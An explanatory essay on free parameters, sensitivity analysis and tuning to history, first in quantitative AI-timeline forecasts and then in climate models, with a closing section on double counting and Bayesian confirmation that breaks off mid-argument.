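# Free parameters and tuning to history in quantitative AI forecasting models

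## What free parameters are and how a forecast is tuned to history

Quantitative AI forecasts are mathematical models that extend a trend to estimate when AI will reach some milestone. The trend may be in the computing power used to train AI systems, in test scores or in economic output. The milestone may be AI that can do all of a company's programming, or AI that outperforms people at most paid work. The practice is older than the current AI industry. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, based on the number of operations the human brain performs each second, and that in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

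Every quantitative AI forecasting model contains free parameters, which are numbers that its theory does not fix and that the modeller has to set some other way. Climate scientists have argued for years about the same problem in their simulations of the atmosphere and oceans, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

### From a trend to a date

The simplest forecast needs a starting level, an annual growth factor and a threshold. A quantity that starts at level S and multiplies by g every year stands at S × g^t after t years. Set that equal to the threshold, take logarithms of both sides, and the waiting time in years is

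time = log(threshold / start) / log(annual growth factor)

The AI Futures Project, which publishes and regularly revises AI forecasts, gives a rough example based on revenue. In late 2025, the leading AI companies were taking in about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. If the milestone is revenue of $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, revenue has to grow 5,000-fold. At the same growth rate, that would take log(5,000) / log(4.1), or about six years, until around the end of 2031.

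The $20 billion and the 4.1 come from data, but the $100 trillion threshold does not, because nobody has seen the milestone and so nobody can measure the revenue at which it arrives. The project describes the right threshold as unclear. Lowering it to $10 trillion moves the date about twenty months earlier. A wrong threshold shifts the date by a fixed amount, whereas a wrong growth rate changes the whole wait in proportion, so it causes the largest errors in distant dates.

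Growth rates also involve some judgement, because someone has to choose which years to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two doubling times for AI's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. The doubling time was 196 days over 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023. The paper's calculations use the shorter one, on the grounds that it better reflects the period in which AI has helped with research. That choice is reasonable but still a judgement, and it shortens the time implied for a hundredfold increase in the horizon from 3.6 years to 2.4.

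Even a forecast's starting level can be a judgement. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) extrapolated coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human coders than its coding AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the uplift at 2x in mid-2026 and the threshold for the milestone at 20x. Because an uplift of 1x means no help, he expected uplift minus one to grow exponentially, doubling every five months. It must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

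The evidence for the 2x varied widely. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x. Putting other values into the formula, one at a time, gives the following waits.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months to the Automated Coder |
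|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today is 4x, as in the staff survey | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x, the bottom of METR's range | 44 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Threshold is 32x | 25 |

This is a small sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a result changes when the modeller changes one input. Here the starting level affects the date the most, though it should be the easiest of the three inputs to observe.

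Larger models have more parameters that can be tuned. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's full model and 8 in METR's own. One of the 33 governs whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last, and changing it alone could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

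### Free parameters and structural choices

A free parameter is a number in a model that the model's theory does not determine, so the modeller must measure, fit or guess it. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is an example, because exponential growth is also compatible with a doubling time of three or nine months.

A structural choice is a decision about the model's form, such as which curve to use or what to leave out. It also changes the result, but it is harder to spot because it does not appear in any list of parameter values. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off, to METR's time-horizon figures for 15 leading models. METR had fitted an exponential. On the sigmoid, growth begins to slow on 6 June 2025, before the paper came out. The sigmoid also ran closer to the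 points, but this is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because it has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two and minimises errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR's line minimises errors in the horizon's logarithm. Ge and colleagues used the sigmoid to show how much of the exponential forecast came from the choice of an exponential, and did not offer it as a forecast.

An economic example is starker. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether AI companies can replace computing power with research labour. If they can, a large supply of AI researchers could speed up progress with no new chips. If they cannot, progress will stall for lack of computing power to run experiments. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input readily replaces the other and below 1 when each is of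 little use without the other. From 27 yearly observations of four companies, Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58. They then changed the model to use the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing power. With the same 27 observations, the estimate fell to −0.10, effectively zero. They say it is not obvious which version is correct. The data for the raw-compute version are better, but if that version were correct, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the estimate so much.

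### Four ways to set a parameter

A modeller can set a free parameter by measuring it directly, fitting it statistically to data, using expert judgement, or adjusting it until the model's output looks right. A single forecast often uses several of these methods.

Measuring a parameter is the most secure way to set it, though the measurements often cover less than the model needs. Whitfill and Wu had one press report of how OpenAI divided its 2024 spending between research and training compute, a ratio of one to three. They applied that ratio to all four companies in every year back to 2014, and they flag this as a significant limitation.

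In a statistical fit, a procedure picks the value that brings the model closest to the data. METR gets its doubling time this way, from the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon. The result can be no better than the data and the assumed form. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example of an absurd result. One way to estimate how fast AI software improves is to measure how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that is a fivefold gain every month, which compounds to a factor of about 240 million a year.

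Forecasters use expert judgement to set the many values that data doesn't determine. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the values in its model rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo's estimate of a five-month doubling time is one example. The staff surveys at Anthropic implied about two months, and correcting for one unusually strong model in the later survey gave about three and a half. He raised the estimate to five partly because two researchers he respects suspected that the true figure was longer.

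The fourth method is to choose a parameter's value by looking at the output it produces. Climate modellers do this routinely. For example, they may adjust how fast ice crystals fall inside simulated clouds until the simulated planet takes in about as much energy as it gives off. In an AI forecast the output is a date, and most forecasters already have a date in mind, so an outsider can hardly tell whether they chose a value because it seemed right for the parameter or because it gave the date they expected. The AI Futures Project reports that its forecasters did their best not to look at results while choosing values, except that Eli Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters. The group adds that its forecasters may still have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

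Adjusting a model's output afterwards is different from tuning its parameters. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He published both dates, so readers can see how much his judgment changed the forecast.

### Tuning, and what counts as a test

Tuning, also called calibration, means adjusting free parameters until a model's output matches chosen observations or expectations. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes tuning from the earlier step of choosing the model's form, but acknowledges that the two can be hard to separate in practice. Some climate modellers dislike the word "calibration" because it sounds like setting an instrument, while tuning may also compensate for an error elsewhere in the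 model.

Suppose a forecaster has AI companies' revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025 and tunes a growth factor to all three years. She then starts the model in 2023, runs it forward and compares the result with what happened. That is a hindcast. Hers will look good, but the growth factor came from those same years, so the match was close to certain before she ran anything. If she presents it as evidence that the model is right, she is double counting, that is, using the same data both to tune the model and to support it. (Whether this is always a mistake is a matter of dispute in climate science.)

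An out-of-sample test compares the model with data that played no part in building or tuning it. For a forecaster with three years of revenue figures ending in 2025, that could be revenue for 2026. Holding back the 2025 figure and tuning to the other two years is a weaker test, because she already knows the 2025 figure and may have chosen exponential growth because of it. Hourdin and colleagues make the same point about climate models. Every climate modeller already knows how much the world warmed in the twentieth century, so that warming can become a tuning target unintentionally. They say that when comparing models on some measure, it is essential to know which of them were tuned to it.

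AI forecasts are now old enough for a few real out-of-sample tests. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated predictions. The AI Futures Project graded it in mid-2026 and found that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the predicted speed, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The forecasters were grading their own predictions, but unlike in a hindcast, the data did not exist when they made them. The result is also evidence against reading the sigmoid of Ge and colleagues as a forecast, because *AI 2027* predicted accelerating progress, and if progress had been levelling off from the middle of 2025, it would have fallen much further behind the scenario.

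### Effective compute

Several of the forecasts depend on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a developer trains with four times as much compute as last year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective, effective compute has risen twelvefold. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses effective compute to calculate a date. It calculates the physical compute available each year from investment and hardware prices, converts that into effective compute using an estimate of algorithmic progress, and compares the result with a threshold, which is a separate estimate of the compute that transformative AI would require.

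Spending and chip sales provide evidence of physical compute, but the efficiency multiplier is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI found that published estimates of its growth range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The post's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though its author says the guess might change from day to day. If the threshold is a million times today's effective compute and physical compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the wait is 6.6 years if efficiency grows 2-fold a year, 3.7 years if it grows 10-fold, and 2.6 years if it grows 50-fold.

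More data of the same kind may not narrow this uncertainty much. The usual statistical fit assumes that software improves steadily over time and that all laboratories have equally good methods at any moment. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that having better methods may lead a company to choose a different amount of compute, so the fit does not separate the effects of methods and compute. According to Epoch AI, the true rate of progress could therefore be as much as nine times slower than one well-known estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the deeper problem that some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. Switching from an older neural network design to the transformer, which current language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in the paper's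 smaller experiments and 26 at thirty times the scale. Part of the apparently steady progress in methods may therefore come from larger training runs. If so, a forecast that multiplies compute by an independent efficiency trend will go wrong once compute stops growing at its old pace.

### When several settings fit equally well

Compute grew over time, so it is hard to tell from the historical record whether progress came from compute or from other changes that happened as time passed. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the data determine one parameter value or whether several combinations of values fit equally well.

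Two sets of parameter values can fit history exactly and still give different forecasts. Suppose a model calculates a response by multiplying a sensitivity by a push, and the past response was 1 unit. A sensitivity of 0.5 with a push of 2 fits that exactly, and so does a sensitivity of 1 with a push of 1. Measuring the past response more precisely would not show which pair is correct. If the future push is 4, the model predicts a response of 2 with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a response of 4 with a sensitivity of 1.

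The ambiguity doesn't affect the forecast if the future is a scaled-up version of the past. If the push in each version doubled, both would predict 2. But the forecasts can differ when conditions change in other ways. In a climate model, for example, overly strong cooling from airborne particles can mask a high sensitivity to greenhouse gases in the historical fit. The model can then exaggerate future warming once the gases dominate.

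*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives an example of two AI forecasts that fit the same history but predict different dates. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate, so a forecaster can model the time horizon as a function of either calendar time or compute and fit the past about equally well. The forecasts diverge because OpenAI projected that its compute growth would slow from about 2028. The calendar-based forecast has AI completing month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by 2029, while the compute-based forecast puts this in 2033. At an 80% success rate, the gap widens to seven years.

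To separate the two explanations, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where compute varied but algorithms did not. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both. They do not consider this result decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to diminish for the largest models. Their forecast also assumes that computing power, rather than the supply of researchers, limits the discovery of better algorithms. If AI researchers can overcome that limit, the delay shrinks or disappears.

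### Why it matters when governments read the forecasts

Someone planning a safety institute or a retraining programme needs to know whether there are three years to prepare or twenty, and a published median does not show how easily different assumptions could have changed it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe planning exercises in 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how much lead time they thought they had. The report rates trends in compute and investment as highly robust signals and specific date predictions as weak ones, because the predictions have no track record and depend heavily on their parameters. Sarma and colleagues do not advise governments to ignore the forecasts. Defence planners prepare for contingencies without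 first agreeing on the odds, and Sarma and colleagues think the difference between 2027 and 2030 hardly matters for planning. A difference as large as that between 2028 and 2049, which METR got by changing a single parameter, does matter. They want independent teams to test influential AI forecasting models as rigorously as others test climate models, publish sensitivity analyses and regularly compare the forecasts with events.

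## How climate models are tuned and how the practice came to be disclosed

A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land that calculates how energy, air and water move between them. Some of its physics, such as the conservation of energy, is firmly established. The rest depends on free parameters. Until about 2012, most published accounts of how modellers set these parameters were brief. Several groups have since described their tuning in detail, and one reported deliberately adjusting its model to match past global warming.

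### Why the models need tuning

A global model divides the atmosphere into cells, typically 25 to 300 km across, and solves the equations of fluid motion on that grid. Most clouds are far smaller than a cell, so the grid cannot represent them. Modellers write an approximate formula, called a parameterisation, for the combined effect of all the clouds in a cell. One such formula estimates how much of a cell is cloudy from its average humidity and temperature. Another represents a field of cumulus clouds as a single plume of warm, moist air rising from the surface.

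These formulas contain constants, some much better known than others. *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers* (Schmidt, Bader and colleagues, 2017) gives examples. Physicists know the strength of gravity very precisely, and laboratories can measure chemical reaction rates with some error. But nobody can measure a constant such as the "erosion rate" of a cloud, because it exists only as a result of how someone wrote the formula and does not correspond to any well-defined physical process.

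Small errors in these constants have large effects. The Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre and sends almost all of that energy back to space, while the oceans absorb about half a watt. According to Hourdin and colleagues, changing this balance by one watt per square metre typically moves a model's global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre overall. Observations do not determine that effect to within 5%, and a 5% error is one watt, which can change the simulated temperature by about as much as the world has warmed since industrialisation.

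For this reason, early models that joined an atmosphere to an ocean quickly drifted away from the real climate. At first, modellers stopped the drift with flux corrections, which artificially add or remove heat and fresh water. As the models improved, most groups gave up flux corrections and adjusted the cloud parameters instead.

### Balancing the energy budget

*Tuning the climate of a global model* (Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues, 2012), one of the first papers devoted entirely to tuning, describes the process at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. Modellers there, as at most centres, begin by running the atmosphere alone, with sea surface temperatures prescribed from observations. Because the sea cannot respond, a run of a few years is enough to compare the sunlight the planet absorbs with the infrared radiation it emits. Both are about 240 watts per square metre in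 satellite measurements.

If the two don't match, the modeller changes an uncertain parameter that strongly affects them and runs the model again. The fall speed of ice crystals is a common choice. When crystals fall faster, fewer ice clouds remain to reflect sunlight, so the planet absorbs more of it. Ice clouds also trap heat, so having fewer of them lets more infrared escape. The modeller has to check both quantities because they could balance while both were wrong.

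Next the modellers connect the atmosphere to the ocean and check whether the global temperature settles near the observed one. They leave this step until late because a simulated ocean takes hundreds or thousands of model years to settle, which can mean months of computing. If the simulated planet ends up too warm or too cold, they adjust the cloud parameters again.

Science of Doom's blog post *Models On and Off the Catwalk Part Four* (2014) quotes the Hamburg paper at length and includes the group's last adjustments.

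| Parameter | Before | After | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the drag that mountains exert on wind | 0.7 | 0.5 | Wind and pressure errors in the Northern Hemisphere |
| Rate at which water in convective clouds turns to rain, per second | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | Too little infrared escaping to space |
| Evenness of liquid clouds | 0.70 | 0.77 | Planet too warm |
| Fraction of convection that overshoots | 0.22 | 0.21 | Planet too warm |
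| Sea-ice freezing parameter | 1/2 | 2/3 | Too little Arctic sea ice |

The group chose all these values by looking at the model's output. The two changes that cooled the simulated planet made low clouds more reflective, although nobody had new evidence that real clouds were more reflective. Mauritsen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of tuning compensates for errors. It balances the energy budget by adjusting a deficient representation of clouds, and does not necessarily improve that representation. They built three versions of the model with different but plausible tunings to see how much their choices mattered. The effect on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was smaller than they had expected.

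Tuning can also hide a fault in another part of a model. Mauritsen and colleagues found that most of the world's climate models seemed to leak energy, so that some of the heat entering the simulation vanished. A modeller who balances the energy budget at the top of the atmosphere without allowing for the leak will get a planet that is too cold. The researchers suspected this was why most models were colder than the real Earth. The coldest and warmest models were almost 3 °C apart, although the models generally reproduced the twentieth century's warming of about 0.7 °C.

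Algorithms can do some of this work by searching for the parameter values that bring the output closest to chosen observations. The full model is too slow to run thousands of times, so the search often uses a fast statistical approximation of it. Hourdin and colleagues warn that such a search may improve the chosen scores while making the simulation worse in ways those scores don't measure. They describe an alternative called history matching, which rules out parameter values that clearly fail and keeps all the others.

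Modelers still tune climate models by hand. *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery* (2025) describes a manual retuning of ICON that involved 13 parameters and about 300 simulations. ICON is a newer model that inherits much of the Hamburg model's physics. Before the retuning, it could reach a reasonable energy balance only by overestimating both the incoming sunlight and the outgoing infrared.

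### A survey of 23 centres

Hourdin and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the major modelling centres in August and September 2014 and received one reply from each of 23 centres. Twenty-two said they adjusted parameters to give their models desired properties. The most common target was the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere, which 70% of the centres called decisive, compared with 26% for the average surface temperature. The centres usually made these adjustments through clouds. Sixty-five percent frequently changed the formulas for droplets and ice crystals within clouds, and 52% frequently changed those for convection.

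The centres disagreed about how much twentieth-century warming should matter when developing a model. It was a very important or decisive consideration for 35% of them, while 30% would not consider it at all. Only 21% used twentieth-century simulations when adjusting parameters. These groups were attending a workshop on tuning, so they may have been more comfortable with the practice than modellers in general.

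Little of this appeared in the scientific literature. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling centres around the world run the same experiments, and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change draw heavily on the results. The project's fifth phase, CMIP5, did not require centres to document their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that many modellers regarded tuning as unavoidable tinkering, closer to engineering than to science and not worth writing up. Some may also have worried that people who reject climate projections would use the disclosures to support their case.

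The second explanation is disputed. Bjorn Stevens of the Max Planck Institute told the journal *Science* that the community had become defensive about tuning. Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at NASA, replied on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, that modellers had discussed tuning in papers for years and that the claim of a general taboo was "demonstrably untrue". But he agreed that the descriptions tended to be brief and that readers found it hard to compare modelling groups.

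### Why different models match the same warming

The disagreement over past warming goes back to a puzzle that Jeffrey Kiehl, an American climate modeller, examined in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (2007). Models differed in climate sensitivity by a factor of two to three, yet they all simulated the twentieth century's warming to within about 25%. One might expect a model that responds twice as strongly to carbon dioxide to simulate much more warming.

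A simple formula from Hourdin and colleagues shows how the models could agree:

past warming ≈ F / (k + d)

F is the forcing, the change that human activity and other influences make to the energy budget, in watts per square metre. The deep ocean takes up heat at a rate k, and d is the extra energy the planet loses to space for each degree it warms. A model with a low d has a high climate sensitivity. Across models, d ranges from about 0.6 to 1.8. With F at 1.7 and k at 0.8, the most sensitive model would have warmed by 1.2 °C and the least sensitive by 0.65 °C. But both would have warmed by 0.85 °C if the forcing were 1.2 in the most sensitive model and 2.2 in the least sensitive.

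Kiehl found this pattern in eleven models. Their total forcing varied by a factor of two, and the more sensitive models had smaller forcings. Much of the variation came from aerosols, airborne particles that mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and altering clouds. Scientists knew the greenhouse gas part of the forcing fairly well, but aerosol cooling varied threefold across the models.

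Critics took the result as an admission. *Kiehl (2007) on Tuning GCMs* (2007), a post on Climate Audit, a blog that scrutinises mainstream climate science, quotes the researcher Eduardo Zorita, who thought that modellers seemed to have chosen their forcings to fit the temperature record. The blog's own, more cautious conclusion was that the models might do little more than embody certain key assumptions, but that this did not make a doubling of carbon dioxide harmless.

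In *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?* (2008), the Swiss climate scientist Reto Knutti found the same pattern in the next generation of models, with a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and forcing. He thought it was unlikely to be chance. Knowing the observed warming can affect which formulas modellers use, which forcing data they select and whether they include an uncertain process.

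He then used a simpler model to test how much the pattern affected projections. He ran it with many combinations of sensitivity and aerosol forcing, and compared a set in which the two were unrelated with a set in which they correlated at −0.5. The correlation narrowed the spread of simulated temperatures by about 20% and barely changed the average. A correlation of −0.8 cut the spread by more than half in the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries but had little effect by 2100, when greenhouse gases far outweighed aerosols.

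Knutti was more concerned about what the models left out. Aerosols alter clouds in two ways, and only 7 of the 23 models included the first and only 5 the second. If the missing cooling came to just half a watt per square metre, the models could match past warming only if their average sensitivity rose by at least 2 °C, to about 5.2 °C, which would make long-term warming much greater. Knutti thought it more likely that the total aerosol effect was small, but he accepted that the agreement with observations might be partly spurious. He did not object to modellers using past warming to constrain their models, as long as nobody then treated the match as independent confirmation.

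Schmidt and colleagues doubt that the pattern reveals tuning, because in any set of models that simulate past warming accurately, those with higher sensitivity must have weaker forcing, whether or not they were tuned to match the warming. They also call the correlation low, at 0.24 for the generation Knutti studied. That figure may be the square of Knutti's own correlation of −0.5, which is 0.25. If so, the two papers agree on the strength of the relationship and differ only on how to interpret it.

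A model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), an American government centre, shows how much one parameter can matter. The model warmed too little over the twentieth century because aerosols had a strong cooling effect through its clouds. After finishing the model, its builders found that lowering the size at which cloud droplets begin to turn into rain made the warming more realistic. But tuning the model to the temperature record in this way would have required sizes smaller than observations support.

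### Who used the warming record

Schmidt and colleagues described how six American centres tuned their climate models. They report that none of the centres tuned directly to the historical temperature trend or tuned climate sensitivity to a value chosen beforehand. Several did, however, apply looser conditions that depended on knowing the world had warmed.

| Centre | Use of the historical temperature trend | Related conditions |
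|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | The present day had to be warmer than the pre-industrial climate | Limit on aerosol cooling; present-day energy imbalance of 0.5–1.0 watts |
| GFDL | None | Ratio of forcing to sensitivity kept close to the previous model's |
| NASA Goddard Institute for Space Studies | None | Aerosol effect on clouds preset in some simulations |
| NASA Global Modeling and Assimilation Office | None | None |
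| National Center for Atmospheric Research | An earlier model had to have a realistic trend, but nobody tuned for it specifically | Limit on aerosol cooling; present-day energy imbalance of 0.5–1.0 watts |
| National Centers for Environmental Prediction | None | None |

The two centres with no conditions work mainly on weather and seasonal forecasts, so they can compare their models with new observations every day.

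Models could meet these conditions and still simulate twentieth-century warming poorly. GFDL rejected any version whose ratio of forcing to sensitivity was substantially lower than its predecessor's. The version it kept had a ratio only about 15% lower, yet it warmed less than the real world did over the century, whereas the predecessor had warmed more than the real world.

A draft of the paper said that the National Center for Atmospheric Research made no attempt to "fine-tune" its historical trend. In the published review exchange, a referee asked whether that meant no tuning or only no fine tuning. The reply was that it meant no tuning, and the revised text says that the centre did not tune for the trend explicitly.

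The journal editor who handled the paper had some doubts about the word "untuned". In julesandjames' *Practice and philosophy of climate* (2017), he accepted that modellers do not repeatedly rerun the twentieth century, adjusting parameters until the curve fits. But he had seen groups run it partway through development, get a poor result and redesign part of the model. He preferred the view of Isaac Held, a GFDL scientist, that the way people develop and judge their models probably builds in the observed warming to some extent. He thought "untuned" might be close enough to the truth, since this influence was limited and the models still disagreed with the data.

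The spread of results supports him on this last point. On RealClimate, Schmidt noted that the CMIP5 simulations warmed by 0.25 to 1.17 °C over the twentieth century. If the modellers had all tuned precisely to the same record, the range would have been much narrower.

### A model tuned openly to past warming

The Hamburg group later tuned its model to match the historical warming record, which most centres said they did not do. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes the decision, how the group did it, and the result.

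The group's previous model had a climate sensitivity of about 3.5 °C and warmed more than the real world over the twentieth century. In 2013 the group corrected several programming errors in the atmosphere code and found that the sensitivity had doubled to about 7 °C. Low tropical clouds, which reflect sunlight, were now disappearing rapidly as the simulated planet warmed.

Reinstating the errors was not an option. The group could have offset the extra warming with more aerosol cooling, but it had no plans at the time to add the necessary aerosol effects. It decided instead to lower the model's sensitivity to about 3 °C. The developers discussed rejecting a sensitivity above 4 °C, and they suppose they would also have rejected one below 2 °C.

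Measuring climate sensitivity normally takes a 150-year simulation with the ocean attached, after a long period for the ocean to settle. To save time, the group ran the atmosphere alone for ten years, once with observed sea temperatures and once with the sea 4 °C warmer. The difference gave d, the extra energy lost to space per degree. They then estimated

new sensitivity ≈ old sensitivity × (old d / new d)

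In the corrected model, d was about half its old value, so the estimate doubled from 3.5 °C to 7 °C. The two runs fitted into a single night, so it was practical to check the sensitivity after each change.

The most effective adjustment was to shallow convection, the process that forms small cumulus clouds. The developers increased tenfold the rate at which the rising air mixes with its surroundings. This moistened the air higher up, so clouds formed through a deeper layer and thinned less as the climate warmed. Other changes then pushed the sensitivity back up to 4.8 °C. Bringing it down again left the Arctic sea ice too thin and tropical land too dry, and the group had to compromise between the three problems. The finished model had a sensitivity of about 2.8 °C, and on average its simulations followed the observed warming closely.

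Mauritsen and Roeckner also used a much simpler model to estimate what would have happened if they had kept the sensitivity at 7 °C. The simulated planet would have warmed about half a degree too much. Raising the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre would have corrected the total warming, but the simulated planet would then have been too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s, because aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and changed little afterwards, while greenhouse warming kept rising. The timing of past warming can therefore help to distinguish between combinations of parameters that produce the same total.

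The choice of 3 °C is harder to defend. Mauritsen and Roeckner say it reflected the group's collective experience in 2014, not an elaborate calculation. The figure is also the best-known estimate of the real climate sensitivity, from an American report of 1979. On RealClimate, Schmidt accepted that there was good evidence against a value as high as 7 °C, but objected to tuning towards a particular value within the plausible range. Mauritsen and Roeckner reply that their target was the temperature record and that they changed the sensitivity only to match it.

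Mauritsen's group had not run the 7 °C model through the twentieth century when they made the decision. In a comment on RealClimate, Mauritsen said they had thought it would probably warm about twice as much as the real world. He still considered it "a damn good model" in other respects, with smaller errors than any of its predecessors. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that earlier generations contained fewer highly sensitive models than a simple statistical argument would predict. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that other groups discarded such models without saying so.

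### What critics made of the disclosures

Judith Curry, an American climatologist who had complained for years about undocumented tuning, welcomed the paper by Hourdin and colleagues as the one she had been waiting for. She argued that modellers had seemed to think their job was to reproduce twentieth-century warming. In her view, the paper left little basis for confident claims about what caused that warming, for high estimates of climate sensitivity or for alarming projections.

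She was right about the documentation, and the modellers who wrote the paper agreed with her, but her conclusion about causes is weaker. As Knutti had explained in 2008, researchers attribute warming to human activity by comparing patterns across regions and over time, while letting the size of the model's response vary. The method can work even after they subtract the global average, the quantity that tuning would affect most directly. Tuning also doesn't always make projections more alarming. In the Hamburg case, it more than halved the model's climate sensitivity.

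*A caveat note on tuning in the development of coupled climate models* raises a different objection from within climate modelling. It argues from experiments with a simple model that tuning improves the match to the past without bringing the physics closer to the truth or significantly improving projections. Tuning also makes one part of the model compensate for errors in another, which hampers later improvements. The paper recommends reconsidering flux corrections, the artificial transfers of heat and water that most groups abandoned, because they require fewer resources than tuning and make the correction easy to see.

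### Documentation in the model comparisons

For CMIP6, the phase after CMIP5, Hourdin and colleagues recommended that every group publish a document on its tuning and link it to the group's data. The document would cover the tuning of individual formulas, then of components such as the atmosphere, and finally of the whole model. Each group would say how it had balanced the energy budget, how far it had used the warming of the twentieth century, and which parameters it had struggled with or pushed to their limits. They also suggested that groups release at least two versions of a model that differ only in their tuning, so that others could see how much the choices mattered.

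Schmidt and colleagues proposed a shorter minimum, in which each group would list the targets it tuned for and the quantities it only monitored, and explain clearly how it used historical trends. A group could put this information in the paper describing its model or in ES-DOC, a shared documentation project. The researchers expected even this to be difficult across all the CMIP6 models, given how much practice varied among just six centres.

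Some groups have disclosed more than the minimum. Mauritsen and Roeckner first described their tuning publicly in a 2015 conference talk, *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model to match 20th Century warming*, and their 2020 paper includes notes on the settings and results of individual experiments. They report that GFDL has also explained how it took the temperature record into account when tuning both aerosol forcing and sensitivity in a later model than the one covered by the survey of six American centres. GFDL had reported no use of the historical trend for that earlier model, so a centre's answer for one model may not hold for the next.

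## Double counting and out-of-sample tests in climate science

About a fifth of the modelling centres that Hourdin and colleagues surveyed used simulations of the twentieth century when adjusting their parameters. Climate scientists and philosophers disagree about whether matching the twentieth century is evidence for a model tuned this way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) said in its fifth assessment report, in 2013, that tuned quantities "cannot be used in model evaluation". Several philosophers think this is too strict. Some climate projections are now old enough to compare with what happened after their publication.

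### The rule against using data twice

Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, use the term "intuitive position" for the strict view that gives a special role to use-novel data, meaning data not used to build or tune the model. Its strongest form forbids all double counting.

The rule against double counting is easy to sympathise with. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and astronomers could adjust it to reproduce the planets' apparent backward motion. The match was poor evidence for an Earth-centred universe, because there was little other reason to make the adjustments. Steele and Werndl accept that scientists should be suspicious when a climate modeller makes an adjustment like this. Scientists have to weigh the better fit against the loss of physical plausibility.

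The philosopher John Worrall put the objection more precisely in 2010. He argued that when someone already accepts a general theory and uses data to choose a specific version of it, the data strongly support that version over other versions but do not support the general theory at all. A forecaster who assumes exponential growth and fits a growth factor of 4.1 has evidence for 4.1 rather than 3, but has not shown that growth is exponential.

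Some cases seem to break this rule. If ten data points lie almost exactly on a straight line, they surely support both a linear relationship and a particular slope. Worrall answers that only some of the data are needed to set the parameters, so the rest can serve as a test. Two points fix a line, which leaves eight to test it. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, object that splitting the data can throw away information, because all ten points are evidence about the slope.

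### The Bayesian reply

Steele and Werndl use Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. On this view, tuning is an ordinary comparison of hypotheses. For example, if a straight line's slope and intercept can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, there are 16 possible lines, and the data favour some of them over others.

The harder case is comparing a whole model, such as "some straight line", with another, such as "some quadratic curve". A Bayesian first gives each setting of a model a weight, which is how plausible it was before anyone saw the data. The probability of the data under the model is then an average:

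probability under the model = sum of (weight of each setting × probability of the data under that setting)

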